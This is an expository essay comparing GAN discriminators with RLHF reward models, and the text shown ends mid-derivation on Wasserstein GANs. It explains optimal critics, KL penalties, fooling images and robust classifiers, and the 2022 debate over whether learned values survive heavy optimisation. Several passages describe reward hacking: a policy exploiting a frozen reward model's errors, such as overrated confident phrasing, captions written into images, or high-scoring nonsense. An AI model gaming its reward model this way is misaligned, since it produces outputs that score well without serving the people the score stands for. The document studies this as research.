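# GAN discriminators and RLHF reward models: what happens when a model is trained against a learned critic

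## How GANs and RLHF each train a model against a learned critic

A generative adversarial network (GAN) is a pair of neural networks that learn together from a collection of examples, most often photographs. One network, the generator, produces new images. The other, the discriminator, scores each image for how likely it is to be a real one from the collection, and training adjusts the generator so that its images score higher. Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues introduced the method in *Generative Adversarial Nets* (2014). GANs drove much of the progress in image generation until diffusion models improved on their results, as Shirvani recounts in *Image Generation Models* (2026).

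Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a way of training language models, including the ones behind chatbots. People compare a model's answers and mark the one they prefer. A second network, the reward model, learns to predict those choices. The language model then trains to write answers that the reward model scores highly.

In both GANs and RLHF, one model trains to raise a score computed by another learned network, the critic. The critic is the discriminator in a GAN and the reward model in RLHF. The model being trained is called the generator or, in reinforcement learning, the policy. Because the critic's score is only an estimate, the generator in either method can raise its score without improving its outputs by the standard the score was meant to measure, which is called reward hacking. The main difference between the methods is that a discriminator keeps learning from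 the generator's latest outputs, while developers usually freeze a reward model before the language model starts to train against it.

### The GAN objective and the best possible discriminator

The generator $G$ takes a list of random numbers $z$ and turns it into an image $G(z)$. The discriminator $D$ takes an image $x$ and returns a number between 0 and 1, its estimate of the probability that $x$ is real. Goodfellow and colleagues gave the two networks a single objective and opposite directions:

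$$\min_G \max_D V(D,G) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_{\text{data}}}[\log D(x)] + \mathbb{E}_{z}[\log(1 - D(G(z)))]$$

The first term is the average of $\log D$ over real images, and it is largest when $D$ gives them scores near 1. The second term, the only one that depends on the generator, is largest when $D$ gives generated images scores near 0. Training adjusts the discriminator's weights to raise $V$ and the generator's weights to lower it.

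Training alternates between the discriminator, which takes $k$ small steps, each on fresh batches of real and generated images, and the generator, which then takes one step. Goodfellow and colleagues used $k = 1$. Training the discriminator to its optimum before every generator step would have required too much computation, and on a finite set of real images it would have led to overfitting.

"Generative Adversarial Nets" also changes the generator's loss in practice. Early in training, the discriminator easily spots generated images and $\log(1 - D(G(z)))$ is nearly flat, so the generator gets almost no signal. If the discriminator scores an image at 0.01, the slope of that expression with respect to the discriminator's raw output (the number before conversion to a probability) has a magnitude of only 0.01. Maximizing $\log D(G(z))$ instead gives a slope of 0.99 and keeps the same fixed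 point.

As Goodfellow pointed out in his *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017), the generator learns about the photographs only through the discriminator. The score a perfect discriminator would give therefore matters a good deal, and it can be derived exactly.

Hold the generator fixed. Write $p_{\text{data}}(x)$ for the probability density of image $x$ among real images and $p_g(x)$ for its density among generated ones. The objective becomes a sum over all possible images:

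$$V = \int \left[ p_{\text{data}}(x)\log D(x) + p_g(x)\log(1 - D(x)) \right] dx$$

A perfect discriminator can set its score at each $x$ separately, so the problem reduces to choosing the number $y$ that maximizes $a \log y + b \log(1-y)$, with $a = p_{\text{data}}(x)$ and $b = p_g(x)$. The derivative, $a/y - b/(1-y)$, is zero at $y = a/(a+b)$. Hence

$$D^*(x) = \frac{p_{\text{data}}(x)}{p_{\text{data}}(x) + p_g(x)}$$

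If an image has density 0.4 under the data and 0.1 under the generator, the discriminator's best score for it is 0.4/(0.4 + 0.1) = 0.8. That score corresponds to odds of 4 to 1, which is the density ratio 0.4/0.1. A good discriminator in effect estimates this ratio, and a score above one half means the generator produces that kind of image too rarely.

If the generator matches the data, the two densities are equal for every image, so the best score is 1/2 everywhere and gives the generator no information. The objective is then $-\log 4$, about −1.39, and Goodfellow and colleagues proved that no generator can push it lower against an optimal discriminator. Their proof that training reaches this point assumes that the discriminator is optimal after every step and that updates are made directly to the distribution $p_g$. Real training doesn't meet the second assumption because it adjusts the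 weights of two neural networks, and the *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* offers no guarantee that it will or won't converge.

### From human comparisons to a trained language model

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes how OpenAI tuned GPT-3 to follow instructions, producing InstructGPT, the standard example of RLHF. About 40 contractors wrote sample answers to prompts, and OpenAI trained GPT-3 to imitate those answers. Contractors then ranked four to nine model answers for each of about 33,000 prompts, and OpenAI trained a reward model with 6 billion parameters on the rankings. Finally, OpenAI used a reinforcement-learning algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO), to raise the language model's reward-model score on 31,000 prompts without human labels.

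Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) used comparisons rather than absolute scores in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* because they had found in early experiments that people struggled to score consistently. Turning comparisons into a score takes a statistical model, usually the Bradley-Terry model. In the form given in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), each item has a hidden positive strength $p$, and a judge prefers item $i$ to item $j$ with probability $p_i/(p_i + p_j)$. A judge therefore prefers an item of strength 4 to one of strength 1 with probability 0.8. The optimal discriminator has the same formula, with an image's densities under the real and generated distributions in place of the two answers' strengths.

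Writing each strength as $e^{r}$ turns the formula into $\sigma(r_i - r_j)$, where $\sigma(t) = 1/(1+e^{-t})$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The number $r$ is the reward. For a prompt $x$ with a preferred answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$, the reward model trains to minimize

$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)\right]$$

If the predicted probability that the labeler prefers the higher-scoring answer is 0.8, the loss is 0.22 when the labeler did prefer it and 1.61 when the labeler preferred the other. The loss depends only on the difference between the two rewards, so adding a constant to the rewards of all the answers to a prompt doesn't change it. A reward therefore has no natural zero and no ceiling. It also has no equivalent of the discriminator's 1/2, the value at which there is nothing left to gain.

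Conventional RLHF, as *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2025) describes it, trains the reward model once on a static dataset and keeps it fixed while the policy trains. In the 2017 work of Christiano and colleagues that brought human preferences into deep reinforcement learning, the reward function kept changing during training, and *B-Pref* (2021) explains that they chose their learning algorithms to cope with that. Ziegler and colleagues also tried retraining the reward model throughout a run, and they got their best summaries that way. But they recommended working in batches, with the reward model frozen within each batch, for practical reasons. The interleaved system was hard to build and debug, and bad labels could enter training before anyone noticed the labeler was unreliable.

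A frozen reward model is reliable only for answers like those it learned from. RLHF therefore charges the policy for moving away from its starting model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, usually the one that has learned to imitate the sample answers:

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \beta\, \text{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

KL here is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over the policy's own answers. It is zero when the two models match and grows as they diverge, and $\beta$ sets the weight of the penalty. In practice, the penalty applies at each token (a word or piece of a word), while the reward comes once, at the end of the answer. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still presents this as the typical objective and gives the usual reason for the penalty, that a policy maximizing the learned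 reward alone may exploit the reward model's errors. InstructGPT's developers included the penalty to limit overoptimization, the stage at which the score still rises while true quality falls.

The best policy for this objective also has an exact form. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give the derivation in full. Define

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

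where $Z(x)$ is whatever constant makes the probabilities sum to 1. Taking logarithms gives $r = \beta \log(\pi^*/\pi_{\text{ref}}) + \beta \log Z$. Put this into the objective, and for each prompt it collapses to $-\beta\,\text{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*) + \beta \log Z(x)$. The second part does not depend on the policy. The first is never positive and reaches zero only when $\pi = \pi^*$, so that is the optimum: the starting model's probabilities, reweighted by the exponential of reward over $\beta$.

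Suppose a prompt has two possible answers, with starting probabilities 0.9 and 0.1 and rewards 0 and 1. At $\beta = 0.5$, the second answer's weight grows by a factor of $e^2$, about 7.4, and its probability rises from 0.1 to 0.45. At $\beta = 0.1$, the factor is $e^{10}$, about 22,000, and its probability rises to more than 99.9%.

### A GAN as reinforcement learning with no reward to win

*Connecting Generative Adversarial Networks and Actor-Critic Methods* (Pfau and Vinyals, 2016) made the connection between GANs and reinforcement learning precise. Actor-critic methods simultaneously train an actor, which chooses actions, and a critic, which is a network that predicts how much reward the environment will give. This use of "critic" is narrower than the one above.

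In their construction, the actor sets every pixel of an image. The environment then randomly shows either the actor's image or a real photograph, and gives a reward of 1 for a photograph and 0 for the actor's image. The critic predicts the reward from the image shown, which makes it a discriminator. For this setup to match a GAN exactly, the actor must have no access to the environment's state (otherwise it could copy the photograph), the critic must train with the discriminator's loss, and the actor must skip its update whenever the environment shows a photograph.

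Unusually, the actor in this environment cannot influence its reward. The random choice determines the reward, so any policy receives 0.5 on average and the true gradient of reward with respect to the actor's behavior is always zero. The critic cannot learn this from examples. It learns whatever features correlate with reward, such as sharp edges, and the actor responds by drawing sharper edges. This does not increase the actor's reward, and the critic soon lowers its prediction for images of that kind. Pfau and Vinyals attribute the adversarial character of GANs to this setup, since in ordinary actor-critic learning the two models have complementary objectives.

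RLHF does not fit the construction, because what a language model writes does affect whether people like it, so a rising score can reflect a real improvement. But a GAN undoes false gains by updating the discriminator, and RLHF has no such step while the reward model stays frozen. If the reward model overrates confident phrasing, the policy's writing can become more and more confident and the score will not come down.

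GANs and RLHF have an older link through inverse reinforcement learning, the problem of inferring a reward from expert demonstrations. *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Wan and colleagues, 2025) describes how Finn and colleagues showed in 2016 that one standard version of this problem is a GAN whose discriminator has a fixed form that includes the reward. At convergence, the generator produces behavior with probability proportional to $e^{R}$, where $R$ is the learned reward. This is the RLHF optimum when $\beta = 1$ and the starting model assigns equal probability to every output. A reward model can therefore be trained as a discriminator, and several groups have since done this with language models.

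### Four differences between the two setups

| | GAN | RLHF in its usual form |
|---|---|---|
| Does the critic change while the generator trains? | Yes, throughout | No, though developers may retrain it between rounds |
| What does the generator receive from the critic? | The score and its gradient | The score alone |
| What is the aim? | To match a distribution of real examples | To raise a score while staying near a starting model |
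| What does a correct label for a new output cost? | Nothing | A person's time |

**Updating.** A critic that keeps training corrects the mistakes the generator is currently exploiting, because the exploits appear in the next batch labeled as fake. However, this also keeps changing the generator's target. Goodfellow observed in the *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* that GANs often drift from one kind of sample to another without settling. A frozen critic gives the policy a fixed target but keeps all its original errors. Pfau and Vinyals also list freezing among the tricks for stabilizing GANs, where it restrains whichever network has become too strong.

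Goodfellow called the generator's situation a "strange kind of reinforcement learning", partly because the generator has access to the gradient of its reward. For a 64 by 64 color image, that gradient contains 12,288 numbers, one for each color value, which show how to make small changes that would raise the score. In RLHF, a language model gets a single number for a whole answer. The reward model is differentiable, but picking a token from a vocabulary is a discrete choice, and the gradient cannot pass back through it. PPO therefore has the policy write answers, uses the reward model to score them, and makes the better-scoring ones more probable. This is probably a slower way to find a critic's weak spots, but a long training run includes so many trials that the policy can still find them.

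**A target or a quantity.** Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, showed that maximizing reward alone drives a language model to put all its probability on the top-scoring output, and that this would happen even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly. With the KL penalty, training does have a target distribution, the $\pi^*$ derived above. This narrows the gap with GANs less than it seems to. A GAN's target is the data, which exist independently of the discriminator, while $\pi^*$ is made out of the reward model's scores, errors included, and the errors enter through an exponential. Ziegler and colleagues scaled their rewards to a standard deviation of 1 and used $\beta = 0.1$ for summaries of news articles. At those settings, overrating a summary by one standard deviation multiplies its weight in the ideal policy by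 about 22,000. (Real training stops well short of the ideal policy, which is some protection.)

The two kinds of target coincide for one reward, the logarithm of the density ratio between the data and the starting model. *The Reward Was in Your Data All Along* (2026), a paper on image generators, starts from the observation that KL-regularized training with this reward has exactly the data distribution as its optimum. In the earlier example, with $\beta = 1$, an output with density 0.1 under the starting model and 0.4 under the data has reward $\log 4$, and reweighting by $e^{\log 4}$ turns 0.1 into 0.4. An optimal discriminator between the data and the starting model gives this ratio. Human preferences in general don't, and they aren't meant to, because they are often collected to get answers better than the ones in the data.

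Every image that reaches a discriminator has a correct label, because the training program records where the image came from. This makes it practical to update the discriminator constantly. A preference label requires a person to read several answers, and people disagree. InstructGPT's labelers agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. When Ziegler and colleagues labeled some of their own data, they picked the same answer out of four about 60% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. A GAN's labels record only an output's origin, however, so a generated output that is better than anything in the data still counts as fake.

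## Fooling images: searching for inputs that a fixed classifier scores highly

Optimizing against a frozen critic doesn't require a generator. Anyone with a trained image classifier can hold its weights fixed and change an image step by step to raise its score for one class, such as "starfish". Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) did this in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, hoping to get recognizable pictures. They mostly got static and abstract patterns that the classifiers labeled as familiar objects with near certainty. They called these fooling images.

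### The networks and the search

The experiments used two networks. LeNet had learned to classify handwritten digits from MNIST, a set of 60,000 small grayscale images, and it got 0.94% of test digits wrong. AlexNet had learned from ImageNet, a set of 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 classes, and its top prediction was wrong for 42.6% of test photographs. For any image, each network outputs a probability for each class, called its confidence in that class, and the probabilities sum to 1.

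The main search method was an evolutionary algorithm that kept the highest-scoring image found so far for each class. At each step, it picked one of these images at random, made random changes to it and ran the result through the network. The new image replaced the stored image for any class in which it scored higher. The algorithm used only the network's scores, not its gradients. A language model in RLHF gets the same kind of information from its reward model.

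Nguyen and colleagues encoded the images in two ways. In the direct encoding, every pixel had its own numbers, which started as random noise and mutated independently. The indirect encoding used a compositional pattern-producing network (CPPN), a small network that takes a pixel's coordinates and returns its color. Evolution built each CPPN from simple functions. For example, a Gaussian of the horizontal coordinate makes an image symmetric from left to right, and a sine of the vertical coordinate makes it repeat from top to bottom. Visitors to the website Picbreeder, who choose which images will have offspring, had used CPPNs to evolve recognizable pictures, and AlexNet often labeled these much as the visitors did.

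### High confidence in unrecognizable images

| Network | Encoding | Generations | Median confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet (MNIST) | Direct | 200 | 99.99% |
| LeNet (MNIST) | CPPN | 200 | 99.99% |
| AlexNet (ImageNet) | Direct | 20,000 | 21.59% |
| AlexNet (ImageNet) | CPPN | 5,000 | 88.11% |

LeNet was easy to fool with either encoding. Within 50 generations, every run with the direct encoding had produced static that LeNet classified as each of the ten digits with at least 99.99% confidence.

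AlexNet was harder to fool with directly encoded images. Even after 20,000 generations, the search had found images that AlexNet classified with over 99% confidence for only 45 of the 1,000 classes. CPPN images scored far higher after a quarter as many generations. Their median confidence was 88.11%, close to the 86.7% median for real photographs that AlexNet classifies correctly. A threshold on confidence would therefore not have separated the fooling images from real ones.

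The CPPN images had some features of the classes the network assigned them. The "baseball" had red stitching on a white background, the "starfish" had the orange of a starfish and the blue of water, and the "remote control" had a grid of buttons. People wouldn't have guessed the labels, but they could often see the connection once they knew them. Many images repeated one motif, and when Nguyen and colleagues erased some of the copies, the network's confidence often fell a little. A real object rarely has dozens of copies of one part, so the researchers inferred that the networks had learned local features more than the overall structure of objects.

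Gradient ascent produced a third kind of fooling image. The search started from the average ImageNet image plus a little noise and followed the gradient of one class's probability with respect to the pixels. It reached 99.99% confidence with images that were mostly unrecognizable. Pulling the image back toward the average image at each step made some features clearer, and mean confidence fell to 98.6%. Adding stronger blurring made some images clearer still, but many classes never reached 99% confidence.

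Some fooling images also worked on networks that the search had never used. Nguyen and colleagues trained pairs of networks that differed only in their random starting weights, and evolved CPPN images against each one. For ImageNet, the other network gave the same top label to 64.4% of the images, though both networks were at least 99% confident in only 6.1%. AlexNet and GoogLeNet, which have different architectures, agreed on 17% to 21% of the images, compared with about 0.1% expected by chance among 1,000 classes. Evolving images against the average confidence of three networks made the search harder, but after 4,000 generations it still found images with at least 90% confidence for 231 classes.

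This matters for reward models because a common defense against a flawed critic is to average the scores of several critics, which removes errors specific to one network but not errors the networks share.

### Adding a class for fooling images and searching again

An obvious remedy is to train a network on the fooling images. Nguyen and colleagues added CPPN fooling images to the training data as an extra class, trained a new network, and repeated the evolutionary search against it.

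On MNIST they did this repeatedly, adding 6,000 fooling images in the first round and 1,000 more in each later round, until they had trained 15 networks, including the original. By then fooling images made up about a quarter of the training set. The search still found images that fooled the retrained networks. Median confidence was above 97% for 12 of these 14 networks and above 72% for the other two, with no downward trend. Error on real digits stayed near 0.9% throughout, so an ordinary accuracy test would not have revealed the original weakness or shown that retraining had failed to fix it.

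On ImageNet, a single round of retraining lowered the classifier's median confidence in newly evolved images from 88.1% to 11.7%. Its accuracy on the original photographs didn't change. The new class had 9,000 fooling images, about seven times the number of photographs in an ordinary class.

"Deep Neural Networks Are Easily Fooled" suggests that CPPN images are easier to tell from photographs than from handwritten digits. To test what the retrained network had learned, the researchers gave it 70 recognizable CPPN images from Picbreeder, and it put 45 of them in the fooling class. The network had learned to detect the CPPN style, so it rejected many recognizable CPPN images along with meaningless ones. This was enough to stop a search that could only produce CPPN images, but a generator that could change its style might have evaded it.

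The extra class gives the network the same kind of label a GAN's discriminator gets, but the retrained network stayed frozen for an entire new search, which ran for 200 generations on MNIST or 5,000 on ImageNet. That is closer to the batch schedule Ziegler and colleagues recommended for RLHF than to a GAN's constant updating. The MNIST result shows that a critic can go through many such rounds without becoming hard to fool.

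### Why confidence can rise far from the data

Nguyen and colleagues' leading explanation was that a classifier learns boundaries between classes. It estimates $p(y \mid x)$, the probability of label $y$ given image $x$, but not $p(x)$, how likely such an image is to occur. The region on the "starfish" side of every boundary can therefore be far larger than the region that contains pictures of starfish.

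A toy case makes the point exact. Suppose an "image" is a single number. Class A produces numbers in a bell curve around −1, class B produces them in a bell curve around +1, both curves have standard deviation 1, and the classes are equally common. Dividing one density by the other gives odds of $e^{2x}$ in favor of B, so the correct probability of B is

$$p(B \mid x) = \frac{e^{2x}}{1 + e^{2x}} = \sigma(2x)$$

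At $x = 1$, the most typical value for class B, the classifier's confidence in B is 0.88. At $x = 5$ it is 0.99995, although class B produces values near 5 about 3,000 times less often than values near 1. A search for the highest confidence will therefore keep increasing $x$ without limit. The classifier is correct, because 5 is much more likely to have come from B than from A. The problem is treating its confidence as a measure of how typical an image is.

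Training also doesn't determine a real network's output far from the examples it was trained on. The optimal discriminator derived above, $p_{\text{data}}/(p_{\text{data}} + p_g)$, becomes 0/0 for an image that neither the data nor the generator produces, so the score there doesn't affect the objective. Likewise, a reward model's loss includes only the answers that people compared, so its reward for a very different kind of answer depends on how the network happens to extrapolate.

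Regions of unwarranted confidence are easy to reach because an image has so many values. Nguyen and colleagues pointed to related work by Goodfellow and others, who attributed large regions of this kind partly to networks behaving almost linearly over short distances. A 224 by 224 color image has 150,528 values. If a score is a weighted sum of these values and the average weight has magnitude 0.1, then moving every value by 0.01, too little to notice, in the direction that raises the score adds about 150 to it.

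### Restricting the search with a model of natural images

If the problem is that the classifier ignores $p(x)$, a natural remedy is to include $p(x)$ in the search objective. In the toy case, a search could use the same classifier but maximize $\log p(B \mid x) + \log p(x)$. By Bayes' rule, this equals $\log p(x \mid B)$ plus a constant, so it peaks at $x = 1$, the center of class B, whereas the first search went to infinity.

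Image generation has used this idea in several forms. Early users of CLIP, a network that scores how well an image matches a caption, searched over the inputs of a GAN generator instead of over pixels (Fort and Whitaker, 2025, *Direct Ascent Synthesis*). The generator turns every input into the kind of image it has learned to make, so the search can't reach most static. *MAGIC* (2022), an image-editing paper, also uses a GAN to narrow the set of images that a classifier could accept. In classifier guidance, a diffusion model builds an image by removing noise in many small steps, and the gradient of a classifier nudges each step toward the desired class. The classifier's quality still matters, and *Enhancing Diffusion-Based Image Synthesis with Robust Classifier Guidance* (2022) reports better images when the guiding classifier has been trained to resist adversarial changes.

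The KL penalty in RLHF is the same type of restriction, with the starting language model serving as $p(x)$. If the reward is $\log p(B \mid x)$ and $\beta = 1$, the formula for the best policy gives exactly $p(x \mid B)$. With a weaker penalty of $\beta = 0.1$, the peak of the best policy moves only from 1 to about 1.65, because confidence has a maximum and can rise little beyond that point.

A reward model's score has no such ceiling. If the reward is the log-odds $2x$, the best policy at $\beta = 0.1$ centers on $x = 21$, twenty standard deviations beyond the middle of class B. The penalty keeps the optimum finite, but nowhere near the data. This number isn't a forecast, because real reward models don't extrapolate in a straight line forever and real training stops early. But it does show that whether a prior keeps the search near the data depends on the prior's weight and on how the critic's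 score behaves far from the data.

### Fixed classifiers that yield natural-looking images

Some searches against fixed classifiers do end in realistic pictures. Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2019), in *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier*, got them by training the classifier differently. Ordinary training minimizes the average loss on the training images. Adversarial training minimizes the loss after the worst small change to each one:

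$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} \mathcal{L}_\theta(x + \delta, y)\right]$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the classifier's weights, $\delta$ is the change to the image and $\varepsilon$ limits the size of that change. A classifier that does well on this objective can't rely on faint patterns that a tiny change would erase, so a search has to change something visible to raise the classifier's score by much.

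Santurkar and colleagues sampled a blurry starting image from a Gaussian fitted to real images of one class, then raised the class score by gradient ascent while keeping the image within a fixed distance of the start. This produced varied and fairly realistic images of ImageNet classes with a standard network architecture and no separate generator. The classifier was only 45% accurate, so its robustness to small changes in the image mattered more here than its accuracy.

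On ImageNet, the paper's images had a better Inception Score than those of BigGAN, then the leading GAN (259.0 to 233.1), but a far worse Fréchet Inception Distance (36.0 to 7.4, where lower is better). The Inception Score comes from another image classifier and rewards confident labels and variety across classes, while Fréchet Inception Distance compares the statistics of generated and real images. The paper attributes the disagreement to its samples being "essentially adversarial examples", since such images tend to make other classifiers confident too.

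Robust training also doesn't guarantee that a classifier learns the intended concept. When the group tried to turn horses into zebras by raising the score of a classifier trained on only those two classes, the search against one version of the classifier changed the background instead of the animal.

It is not settled why robust classifiers work so well for this purpose. *MAGIC* cites one explanation, that adversarial training makes a classifier learn higher-level features, and a competing conjecture, that it keeps the gradients closer to the set of natural images. Either effect would produce visible, meaningful changes during a short search, but only the first implies that the classifier represents the class better.

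Fort and Whitaker kept standard CLIP models as the critic and changed the search method. Plain pixel optimization against these models yields noise-like patterns. Their method instead writes the image as a sum of layers, from a single color patch (1 by 1) up to full resolution (224 by 224), and adjusts all the layers at once. Random shifts and added noise at each step keep the search from relying on exact pixel positions. After 100 steps, the result is a coherent picture of, for example, a volcanic eruption in Iceland, and its mix of coarse and fine detail matches that of natural photographs.

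The layers probably help by letting large shapes and colors form before fine static does. The 1 by 1 layer affects all 50,176 pixels, so its gradient adds up small contributions from the whole image, and it can change faster than a value in the finest layer, which affects one pixel. The finest layer can still represent any image by itself, including the high-scoring noise patterns, but the method makes a short search unlikely to reach them.

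The search also sometimes used a cruder exploit, writing the caption into the picture, because CLIP gives a high score to an image that contains the caption's words. These written captions looked natural enough for the layered search to find them, so a person had to notice the problem and correct the score. Fort and Whitaker subtracted a fraction of the image's match to the phrase "Optical Character Recognition" to discourage written captions, and used a similar correction to stop several pictures from piling up in one image.

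### Searching over text instead of pixels

One could run the same search against a language reward model by holding the prompt and the model fixed and looking for the answer with the highest reward. Plain gradient ascent can't be applied to the words themselves, because a word can't be changed slightly the way a pixel's color can. An evolutionary search is still possible, since it needs only a way to alter an answer and a score for the result.

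Reward models share the weakness that made the image search work, since their training leaves the reward for a string of random words almost unconstrained. Some nonsense strings very likely receive high rewards, but the image results don't show how long a search would take to find them. AlexNet was hard to fool by changing one pixel at a time and much easier to fool with CPPNs, so the search time could depend heavily on how the search edits text.

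An RLHF policy starts from a model that already writes fluently, and the KL penalty discourages it from moving far from that model. This makes its search more like those that use a generator or layers, and its exploits are more likely to resemble CLIP's written captions than static. An answer can be fluent and relevant and still be full of whatever the reward model overrates.

### The 2022 dispute about generated faces

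These experiments bear on an argument about AI risk. In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, Katja Grace (2022) listed gaps she saw in the case for expecting superhuman AI to cause an existential catastrophe. Among other claims, she questioned Eliezer Yudkowsky's claim that human value is fragile. In his example, an AI whose goals left out people's desire to avoid boredom might fill the future with one pleasant moment repeated endlessly.

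Grace replied that this concerns setting a whole component to zero, while a system that learns from many examples is more likely to make small errors. She noted that a face without a nose doesn't look like a face, but image generators almost never leave out the nose. She pointed to a website of faces generated by StyleGAN and showed eight that she hadn't hand-picked. She thought that if AI learned her values as well as it had learned faces, it might plausibly carry them out better than she could.

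Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute answered that he would be impressed when the image that scored highest on a model's learned idea of a face looked human. He was comparing that image to what an AI would find if it searched for whatever scored highest on its learned idea of the good.

Other participants objected that nobody generates images of faces by maximizing a discriminator's score. A generator draws samples from a distribution, and its most typical sample is an ordinary face. Soares's defenders replied that people avoid maximizing the score because they know it would give bad images. They were concerned about systems that must find unusually good plans, for which sampling typical plans wouldn't be enough. Such a system needs a critic that stays accurate under heavy optimization, which is much harder to get than a good model of typical cases.

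For ordinary classifiers, the fooling images support Soares's claim. Three different search methods produced unrecognizable images with high scores, and the CPPN images fairly illustrate what a network can leave out when it has learned only to tell classes apart. None of these experiments maximized the score of a face discriminator. The results from robust classifiers and the layered search weaken any claim that optimizing an image against a fixed network must produce nonsense. But they don't show that the highest-scoring image would look natural, because Santurkar and colleagues kept the search near a realistic starting point and Fort and Whitaker stopped after 100 steps.

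Grace's observation about StyleGAN's faces still holds. They are good evidence that a network can learn a complicated concept from examples without dropping an essential part, and fooling a classifier doesn't change what the generator learned. Her inference from faces to values is weaker. It holds if an AI will use its learned values roughly as a generator uses its model of faces, to produce typical good behavior. If the AI instead searches for actions that a learned critic scores highly, the experiments with fooling images are a closer comparison.

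The objection that nobody uses a discriminator as a target is correct about image generation but much less persuasive for RLHF, which maximizes the reward model's score. The KL penalty and limited training keep RLHF short of the pure search that Soares described, though how far short depends on the settings.

One participant predicted that a GAN's faces would turn strange if the generator kept training after the discriminator stopped, and likened this to reinforcement learning after people stop supplying labels. The MNIST retraining experiment gives this some support, since a network that stopped learning was soon fooled again, but each round of that experiment began a new search instead of training an existing generator further. One can prove that such drift occurs in the Dirac-GAN, a model with two parameters, and researchers have run a version of the test with language models. Defenders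 of Grace's analogy proposed continuing to retrain the discriminator as the generator improves. For an AI's values, the success of this approach depends on people being able to recognize bad outputs, which is much easier with a distorted face than with a plan whose harm shows up years later.

The two sides also disagreed about priors. A defender of the face analogy argued that future planning systems could work like guided diffusion, with a critic steering a model of realistic plans. He acknowledged that increasing the critic's influence in existing systems of this kind produces plans that score higher but are less realistic. A critic of the analogy replied that staying close to typical examples sacrifices quality, and that the best plans may be unlike anything in the data. As a test, he proposed training a diffusion model on every kind of image except faces, then using a classifier to steer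 it toward a face. He expected the results to be poor or nightmarish.

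## Wasserstein GANs and spectral normalization: limiting how steeply the critic's score can change

A discriminator can be accurate but useless for training a generator. Suppose it scores every real image at 1 and every generated image at 0, and its scores barely change when an image changes slightly. The generator then gets almost no information about which changes would raise its score. GAN researchers call this the vanishing gradient problem.

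GAN researchers' best-known remedy was to limit how steeply the critic's score can change as its input changes. Under this limit, the score can't jump suddenly between two flat regions. It has to rise gradually from the generated images to the real ones, which gives the generator a slope to follow. The limit might also protect a reward model, because an exploit often raises the score a lot with a small change to the input.

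### Why a perfect discriminator gives almost no gradient

In *Towards Principled Methods for Training Generative Adversarial Networks*, Arjovsky and Bottou (2017) trained a standard convolutional GAN for 1, 10 or 25 passes through its data. They then froze the generator and trained a discriminator against it from scratch. The discriminator sometimes reached perfect accuracy in fewer than 50 steps, and its error fell quickly to zero even against the generator trained for 25 passes, whose images were very good. As the discriminator trained, the generator's gradient shrank by as much as five orders of magnitude over 4,000 steps.

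Their explanation is geometric. A generator that turns 100 random numbers into an image with 12,288 color values can reach only a thin sheet, of at most 100 dimensions, within the space of images. Real images probably occupy a thin set too. Two such sheets almost never overlap over more than a negligible part of either, just as two curves drawn on a page usually cross only at isolated points. A discriminator can therefore output a constant 1 around nearly all real images and a constant 0 around nearly all generated ones.

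Arjovsky and Bottou also bounded the generator's gradient when the discriminator is almost perfect. The slope of the generator's original loss, $\log(1 - D)$, has magnitude $\|\nabla D\|/(1-D)$. If $D$ is within $\varepsilon$ of the perfect discriminator in both value and slope, the numerator is at most $\varepsilon$ and the denominator is at least $1 - \varepsilon$. The generator's gradient is then smaller than $M\varepsilon/(1-\varepsilon)$, where $M$ measures how much the generator's images change when its weights change. At $\varepsilon = 0.01$, this bound is about 1% of $M$.

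The usual substitute, maximizing $\log D$, replaces a vanishing gradient with an erratic one. The new gradient is $\nabla D/D$, and when the discriminator is nearly perfect, $\nabla D$ and $D$ are both close to zero, so a small error in either can change the ratio greatly. Arjovsky and Bottou modeled these errors as independent noise and proved that the updates then have infinite variance. They considered the independence assumption too strong, but in their experiments the gradients did grow and become noisier as the discriminator improved, and the resulting updates made the images worse.

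### Two points on a line

The problem lies partly in how the GAN objective measures the difference between two distributions. Against an optimal discriminator, the objective equals $2\,\text{JSD} - \log 4$, where JSD is the Jensen-Shannon divergence:

$$\text{JSD}(P, Q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\text{KL}(P \,\|\, A) + \tfrac{1}{2}\text{KL}(Q \,\|\, A), \qquad A = \tfrac{1}{2}(P + Q)$$

Suppose the data always equal 0 and the generator always outputs the number $t$. If $t$ is not 0, the average distribution $A$ puts probability 1/2 on 0 and 1/2 on $t$. Each KL term is then $\log(1/\tfrac{1}{2}) = \log 2$, so the divergence is also $\log 2$, or about 0.69. It has this value whether $t$ is 100 or 0.001, and drops to 0 only when $t$ is 0. At $t = 0.001$, the divergence therefore gives the generator no information that it is close or about which way to move.

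*Wasserstein GAN* (Arjovsky, Chintala and Bottou, 2017) proposed using the Wasserstein distance, or earth mover's distance, instead. It is the least work needed to rearrange one distribution into the other, where the work of moving some probability is its amount times the distance it moves. Here all the probability must move from $t$ to 0, so the Wasserstein distance is $|t|$, which falls steadily as the generator approaches the data.

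Searching over every possible rearrangement is impractical for images. A classical theorem gives an equivalent form that a neural network can approximate:

$$W(p_{\text{data}}, p_g) = \max_{\|f\|_L \le 1} \; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_{\text{data}}}[f(x)] - \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_g}[f(x)]$$

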